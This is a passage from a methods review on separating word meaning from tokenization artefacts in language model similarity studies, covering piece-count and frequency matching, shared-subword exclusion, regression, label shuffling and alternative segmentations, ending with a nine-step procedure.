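Wang's filter included nouns that were a single piece either with or without a leading space. A noun that passes only without the space would still be split when it appears mid-sentence, so researchers who copy the filter should check the form they give the model.

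*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) shows a larger reduction in usable items. It studies how a model's vectors for two vocabulary entries change as the model learns to associate them. Keeping only entries that are words in WordNet reduced the usable vocabulary from about 28,000 to 2,400 in Llama 2 7B, and from about 10,000 to 4,800 in Llama 3.2 1B. The larger figures include word fragments, so the differences are not counts of lost words. The choice of items also affected the result. Specially constructed pairs produced a U-shaped pattern, which was largely replaced by a steady decline with real words, which compete more strongly with other vocabulary entries during prediction.

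Keeping only single-piece words is most useful as a second analysis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) examines how word frequency relates to agreement between models about which words are neighbours. Repeating the analysis with this filter gave consistent results. If an effect disappears under the filter, splitting may have caused it, or the effect may exist only for rarer words.

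### Matching piece count and frequency

Researchers can keep split words if they match piece counts exactly. Rare words might seem to have more stable representations only because they have more pieces. To check this, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) repeats its experiments with only two-piece words, since every category has enough of them, and finds the same pattern. This removes differences in piece count, but two-piece words can still share a piece or differ in frequency.

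Matching on frequency as well as piece count leaves few word pairs for each comparison. With three piece counts (one, two, and three or more) and five frequency bins, there are 15 types of word and 120 possible combinations of two types. A concept with 30 words yields 435 pairs, fewer than four per combination on average. Many combinations will contain no pairs, or only within-concept pairs, so they contribute nothing to the comparison.

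Restricting words to a single frequency band is less demanding than matching them individually, but less exact. When Garí Soler and colleagues did this with SPLIT-SIM, they kept, among pairs of single-sense nouns, 33 percent of single-piece pairs, 17 percent of mixed pairs and 9 percent of split pairs. The single-piece words were still four times as frequent as the split words, because they clustered near the top of the band and the split words near the bottom. Pairing each split word with a single-piece word of nearly equal frequency would avoid this, but would mean discarding every word without a close match.

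In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) matched sentences rather than words. They tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to a slightly different ungrammatical one, using either common or very rare words. Both sets of sentences averaged just under eight words, but those with common words averaged 9.7 subwords and those with the rarest words averaged 14.0.

Across seven models, accuracy averaged 1.5 percentage points lower with the rarest words. White and Arase then matched common-word and rare-word items whose subword counts differed by at most one. This kept 33.6 percent of the items and increased the drop to 2.4 points. Requiring equal counts kept 20.7 percent and increased it to 2.7 points.

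Piece count therefore doesn't explain the drop. But the larger figures are not necessarily more accurate, because matching tends to select rare-word sentences with unusually few pieces and common-word sentences with unusually many. For this reason, White and Arase treat the matched analysis as a robustness check, not a controlled estimate of the frequency effect.

### Excluding pairs that share a piece

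Excluding word pairs that share a subword removes the effect of exact overlap but not the effect of subword count. It can also create a new imbalance, because words with more subwords are more likely to share one and so to be excluded. Researchers should match subword counts again afterwards.

A test for overlap that looks only for identical pieces will miss pairs such as BERT's *conservative* and *##conservative*, which could have similar vectors if they occur in similar contexts.

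How often word pairs share subwords varies by language and word list. Shared subwords were common in the 17 languages that Haslett and colleagues studied, but almost absent from their English pairs.

Cárdenas Piepereit avoided overlap by choosing 12 pairs of associated words and 12 pairs of near-synonyms, all with dissimilar forms. The associated pairs scored significantly above random pairs at all five tested layers in Qwen2 and Mistral. Only in Mistral did the near-synonyms do so at every layer. At layer 8 of Phi-3, the near-synonyms averaged 0.689, below the random pairs' average of 0.805. Each set has only 12 pairs, and the published method describes no matching for piece count or frequency, so it is hard to tell how much these results reflect meaning.

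Cárdenas Piepereit also ran the tests on untrained versions of two models, and none of 20 results was significant. This is a useful check for shared pieces in a word list. An untrained model gives a shared piece the same random vector in both words, so a list with many shared pieces would still produce high scores. But the check can miss differences in piece count, because random vectors have a baseline similarity near 0, where the averaging formula predicts no count effect.

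### Regression

Regression uses all the pairs and estimates the effect of the concept while accounting for the other properties. In the averaging formula, each additional piece adds less to the similarity than the one before, and a shared piece adds most when the words have few pieces. A regression with one coefficient for the number of pieces and one for the number of shared pieces therefore does not fit the formula.

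A better model has a separate constant $\gamma$ for each combination of piece counts $m$ and $n$ and number of shared pieces $s$:

$$\cos_{ij} = \beta C_{ij} + \gamma_{m,n,s} + \delta(\log f_i + \log f_j) + \lambda\,|\log f_i - \log f_j| + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$C_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ belong to the same concept and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the effect of sharing a concept. The $\lambda$ term accounts for the gap between the two words' frequencies, which Garí Soler and colleagues found to affect how well models rank pairs. This is stratification with a smooth adjustment for frequency instead of bins.

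The regression adjustment keeps more data than matching, but it assumes that a straight-line trend continues where there are no data. If every split word in the list is rare, the regression can only estimate results for common split words by extending that line. Matching would reveal the gap, because the common words would have no split partners.

The pairs are also not independent. With 30 words, each word appears in 29 of the 435 pairs, so one unusual word can affect 29 scores. Treating the pairs as 435 independent observations would make the result look far more certain than it is. Wang had a similar problem, with many measurements per noun, and grouped the errors by noun. A calculation on pairs should account for both words in each pair.

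Wang's regression also helps in judging the size of a frequency effect. As a noun was repeated, the probability that a model later gave it usually rose and then fell. With the main prompt, the average fall from the peak was 46 percent. The fall was about 3.6 percentage points smaller for a word ten times as frequent. Wang also reports that differences between models and prompts explained about 60 times as much variance as frequency did, but that comparison is less informative here because two concepts tested in one model with one prompt can still differ in frequency.

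### Shuffling labels within bins

Shuffling is a way to test whether a matched difference could have arisen by chance. The researcher groups words by piece count and frequency, randomly reassigns the concept labels within each group, and recalculates the difference. If $b$ of $N$ shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + N}.$$

Shuffling the labels of words rather than pairs accounts for each word appearing in many pairs. Every shuffled concept also has the same piece counts and roughly the same frequencies as the real one. But a group that contains only words from the concept doesn't change when its labels are shuffled, so it provides no evidence.

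Shuffling doesn't account for shared pieces. If many fruit names end in *berry*, most shuffles will separate them, and the real concept will score higher than its shuffled versions even if overlap is the only cause. Researchers need to exclude pairs that share a piece before shuffling, or move words with a common piece as a group.

*Learning to Read Out* applies this idea to probes. It compares its probes for 35 WordNet categories in Pythia-160M with three controls:

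- A metadata-only probe receives no word vectors. Its inputs are surface properties such as frequency in a sample of text, length in characters, vector length and whether the piece begins with a space.
- Matched random sets replace each category with other vocabulary entries that have similar metadata.
- Label shuffles reassign the category labels among entries with similar metadata.

Early in training, the metadata-only probe predicts some categories well, so metadata alone can produce what looks like a concept. From step 512 of 143,000 onward, the real probes have a higher median accuracy than the metadata-only probe. By step 1,000, all 35 categories exceed the 95th percentile of both the random sets and the shuffles.

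In the final model, the median balanced accuracy is 0.874, and the median of those 95th-percentile thresholds is about 0.60. A researcher who used 0.50 as the standard would therefore have accepted some results that false categories can match. Each threshold is based on only 20 random sets or shuffles, so the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. With 999 shuffles, it would be 0.001.

This is good evidence that metadata doesn't explain the categories, but it has limits for work on word similarity. The probes use the model's output vectors, not its activations, and the study controls for piece count by leaving out split words. This excluded ten of WordNet's 45 categories because they had fewer than 20 usable entries, including weather verbs, which had one.

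To include split words, a researcher could add piece count to the metadata. The metadata-only probe would then measure how much accuracy can come from count leakage. The researcher would still need a piece-disjoint split to prevent piece leakage.

### Cutting the same word in different ways

All the controls so far compare different words, which may differ in ways nobody has measured. Splitting the same word into subwords in several ways avoids this problem, because the word's meaning, spelling and frequency stay the same while the number of subwords changes.

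A model accepts any sequence of subwords from its vocabulary. BPE always splits a word the same way, but *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of alternative splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) samples uniformly from all possible splits of a text. Since every split spells the same text, any difference in the model's output must come from the split.

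Uniform sampling is less suitable for a test of piece count, because it favours cuts with many pieces. If every string of letters in a six-letter word were in the vocabulary, it could be cut in 32 ways: 1 with one piece, 5 with two, 10 with three, 10 with four, 5 with five and 1 with six. The average would be 3.5 pieces, more than most words have in practice. Choosing the piece count first and then sampling a cut with that count is better.

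Researchers could also use Busigin and Pinter's artificial cuts to measure the count effect in decoder models. They would take unrelated pairs of single-piece words, cut both words into two and then three pieces, and compare the average similarity scores at every layer. Because the word pairs stay the same, any rise would have to come from the cutting.

A variation would isolate the effect of a shared piece by splitting one of the words differently. For example, *poor* and *error* share their last piece when they are split as *po* + *or* and *err* + *or*. If the vocabulary contains *oor*, the researcher can split *poor* as *p* + *oor* instead, which removes the shared piece but keeps the piece counts the same. The average difference in scores over many such pairs would estimate the effect of sharing.

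The main drawback of artificial cuts is that they are unfamiliar, like *advance* + *d* in Llama 2, so a change in score might reflect the unfamiliarity instead of the piece count. Also, a researcher can cut a single-piece word into two to match a word that the tokenizer already splits, but cannot turn the split word into a single piece.

### When a shared piece is a real morpheme

The main objection to excluding word pairs that share pieces is that many of these pieces are morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. *Cranberry* and *gooseberry* both contain *berry* because both are berries. If a tokenizer keeps *berry* intact, the shared vector may rightly make the two words score as similar, and excluding the pair would discard information about meaning.

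The evidence supports this objection. Haslett and Cai found that words that share a piece tend to be related in meaning, and Garí Soler and colleagues found that models usually rank words better when splitting leaves their roots intact. Results from the bilingual models trained by Kallini and colleagues also support it. On a test of whether one Arabic sentence follows from another, the model that shared only pieces with similar meanings was 61 percent accurate, compared with 49 percent for the model that shared only pieces with dissimilar meanings.

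How words should be matched depends on what the researcher wants to show. A high similarity score for *cranberry* and *gooseberry* at the embedding layer is evidence about their shared subword, *berry*, rather than about either word. Excluding the pair loses information about the vocabulary but prevents the shared subword from distorting a claim about words.

Researchers can keep both kinds of information by reporting related and unrelated overlapping pairs separately, alongside pairs with no overlap:

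| | No shared piece | Shared piece |
|---|---|---|
| Related in meaning | *accordion*, *guitar* | *cranberry*, *gooseberry* |
| Unrelated in meaning | *accordion*, *fuel* | *marina*, *marinate* |

In a real test, all four groups should have the same piece counts and similar frequencies. The difference in similarity between related and unrelated pairs that share no piece measures the effect of meaning without overlap. The difference between unrelated pairs with and without a shared piece measures the effect of overlap.

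Overlapping pairs are informative when compared across layers. At the embedding layer, related and unrelated overlapping pairs should score about the same, apart from any similarity between their remaining pieces. If the model then combines the pieces into words, similarity in the last-piece readout should fall for unrelated pairs such as *poor* and *error* but stay high for related pairs. A growing gap would be evidence of word-level meaning that we would miss if we excluded overlapping pairs.

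The labels should come from people or a dictionary, not from another language model, which may itself give higher similarity scores to words that share pieces. A database of word parts such as MorphoLex can help, but the researcher must still check for false matches such as *marina* and *marinate*. The *ing* in *running* and *thinking* is a real morpheme, but sharing a grammatical ending doesn't put two verbs in the same concept. A test of concepts should therefore group such pairs with other words that share pieces but are unrelated in meaning.

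Pairs of unrelated words that share subwords may be scarce, especially in English, so this group will often be the smallest. If it has only a few pairs, a researcher can report each pair's score but can't conclude much from the average.

### Letters are not pieces, and tokenizers differ

Matching words by letter count doesn't match them by piece count. BERT keeps the nine-letter *accordion* whole but splits the seven-letter *ashtray* into *ash* + *##tray*. At the embedding layer, the mean readout depends on the number of pieces and their vectors, not on the number of letters.

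For other questions, length in letters matters more than piece count. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players form words from seven given letters. All the models found fewer of the long words. Among the Qwen models, which share a tokenizer, piece count had no further predictive value after controlling for length in letters (partial correlation −0.004). The puzzle requires models to check each letter, so this result doesn't carry over to cosine similarity. But it shows that length in letters and piece count can have different effects, so a study that controls for one should also report the other.

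Researchers also need to repeat the matching for every tokenizer. In White and Arase's analysis, matching to within one piece kept about 28 percent of the items for the Llama and Qwen models, 38 percent for Gemma and 48 percent for Mistral. The share was the same, within rounding error, for two models of different sizes from the same family, as one would expect if the tokenizer determines how many items are lost.

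When models have different tokenizers, matching words separately for each model keeps more words but tests the models on different lists. Using only words that are suitable for every tokenizer gives one common list but keeps fewer words. Wang's common list kept 64 percent of the candidates, while the list for SmolLM2 alone kept 99 percent. If a difference between models appears with separate lists but not with the common list, the choice of words may have caused it.

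### A procedure for one concept comparison

The following steps combine these controls for a researcher who wants to know whether words from one concept are closer together than other words.

1. **Choose the words and the claim first.** Decide which words belong to the concept, which comparison words to use and what counts as a difference, before computing any scores. Include more comparison words than concept words, since matching will discard many of them.

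2. **Record the pieces as the model receives them.** Put every word in the same few sentences, away from the first position, and tokenize the whole sentence. For each word, note the pieces, piece count, frequency and length in letters. For each pair, note any shared piece and its position.

3. **Match, and report the losses.** Group pairs by their piece counts and by the frequency of both words. Drop groups that contain only within-concept or only between-concept pairs. List the words that remain, because the result applies only to words like these.

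4. **Separate the overlapping pairs.** Base the main result on pairs with no shared piece. Report related and unrelated overlapping pairs separately, with their numbers.

5. **Measure the embedding layer.** Compute the matched difference before any transformer block has run. For split words, this shows how much similarity the pieces supply without being combined. For single-piece words, the embedding can already contain the word's meaning, so a difference there is not necessarily an artefact. Report single-piece and split words separately for this reason.

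6. **Use a second readout.** Repeat the measurement with both the mean and last-piece readouts. If only the mean readout shows a difference for split words, it may come from vectors that the model has not combined. Centre the vectors with an average from the matched words, and check whether the result depends on centring.

7. **Report every layer.** Cosines have different baselines and spreads at different depths, so also give a measure based on order: the chance that a within-concept pair scores higher than a between-concept pair from the same group. It is 0.5 when the concept makes no difference. A single late layer is not a safe substitute for the full curve, since word form outweighed meaning at every layer that Ait Hou and Hwa tested.

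8. **Shuffle the labels within the matched groups.** Run at least 999 shuffles, and recalculate the whole curve each time. For each shuffle, keep the largest difference at any layer and compare it with the largest real difference. This prevents a chance result at one of 32 layers from looking significant.

9. **Vary the cuts.** Take the single-piece words from the list, cut them into two and three pieces, and repeat the comparison. If the concept's advantage survives at the layers where the model has combined the pieces, it doesn't depend on one particular cut. For a model with a different tokenizer, start again from step 2.
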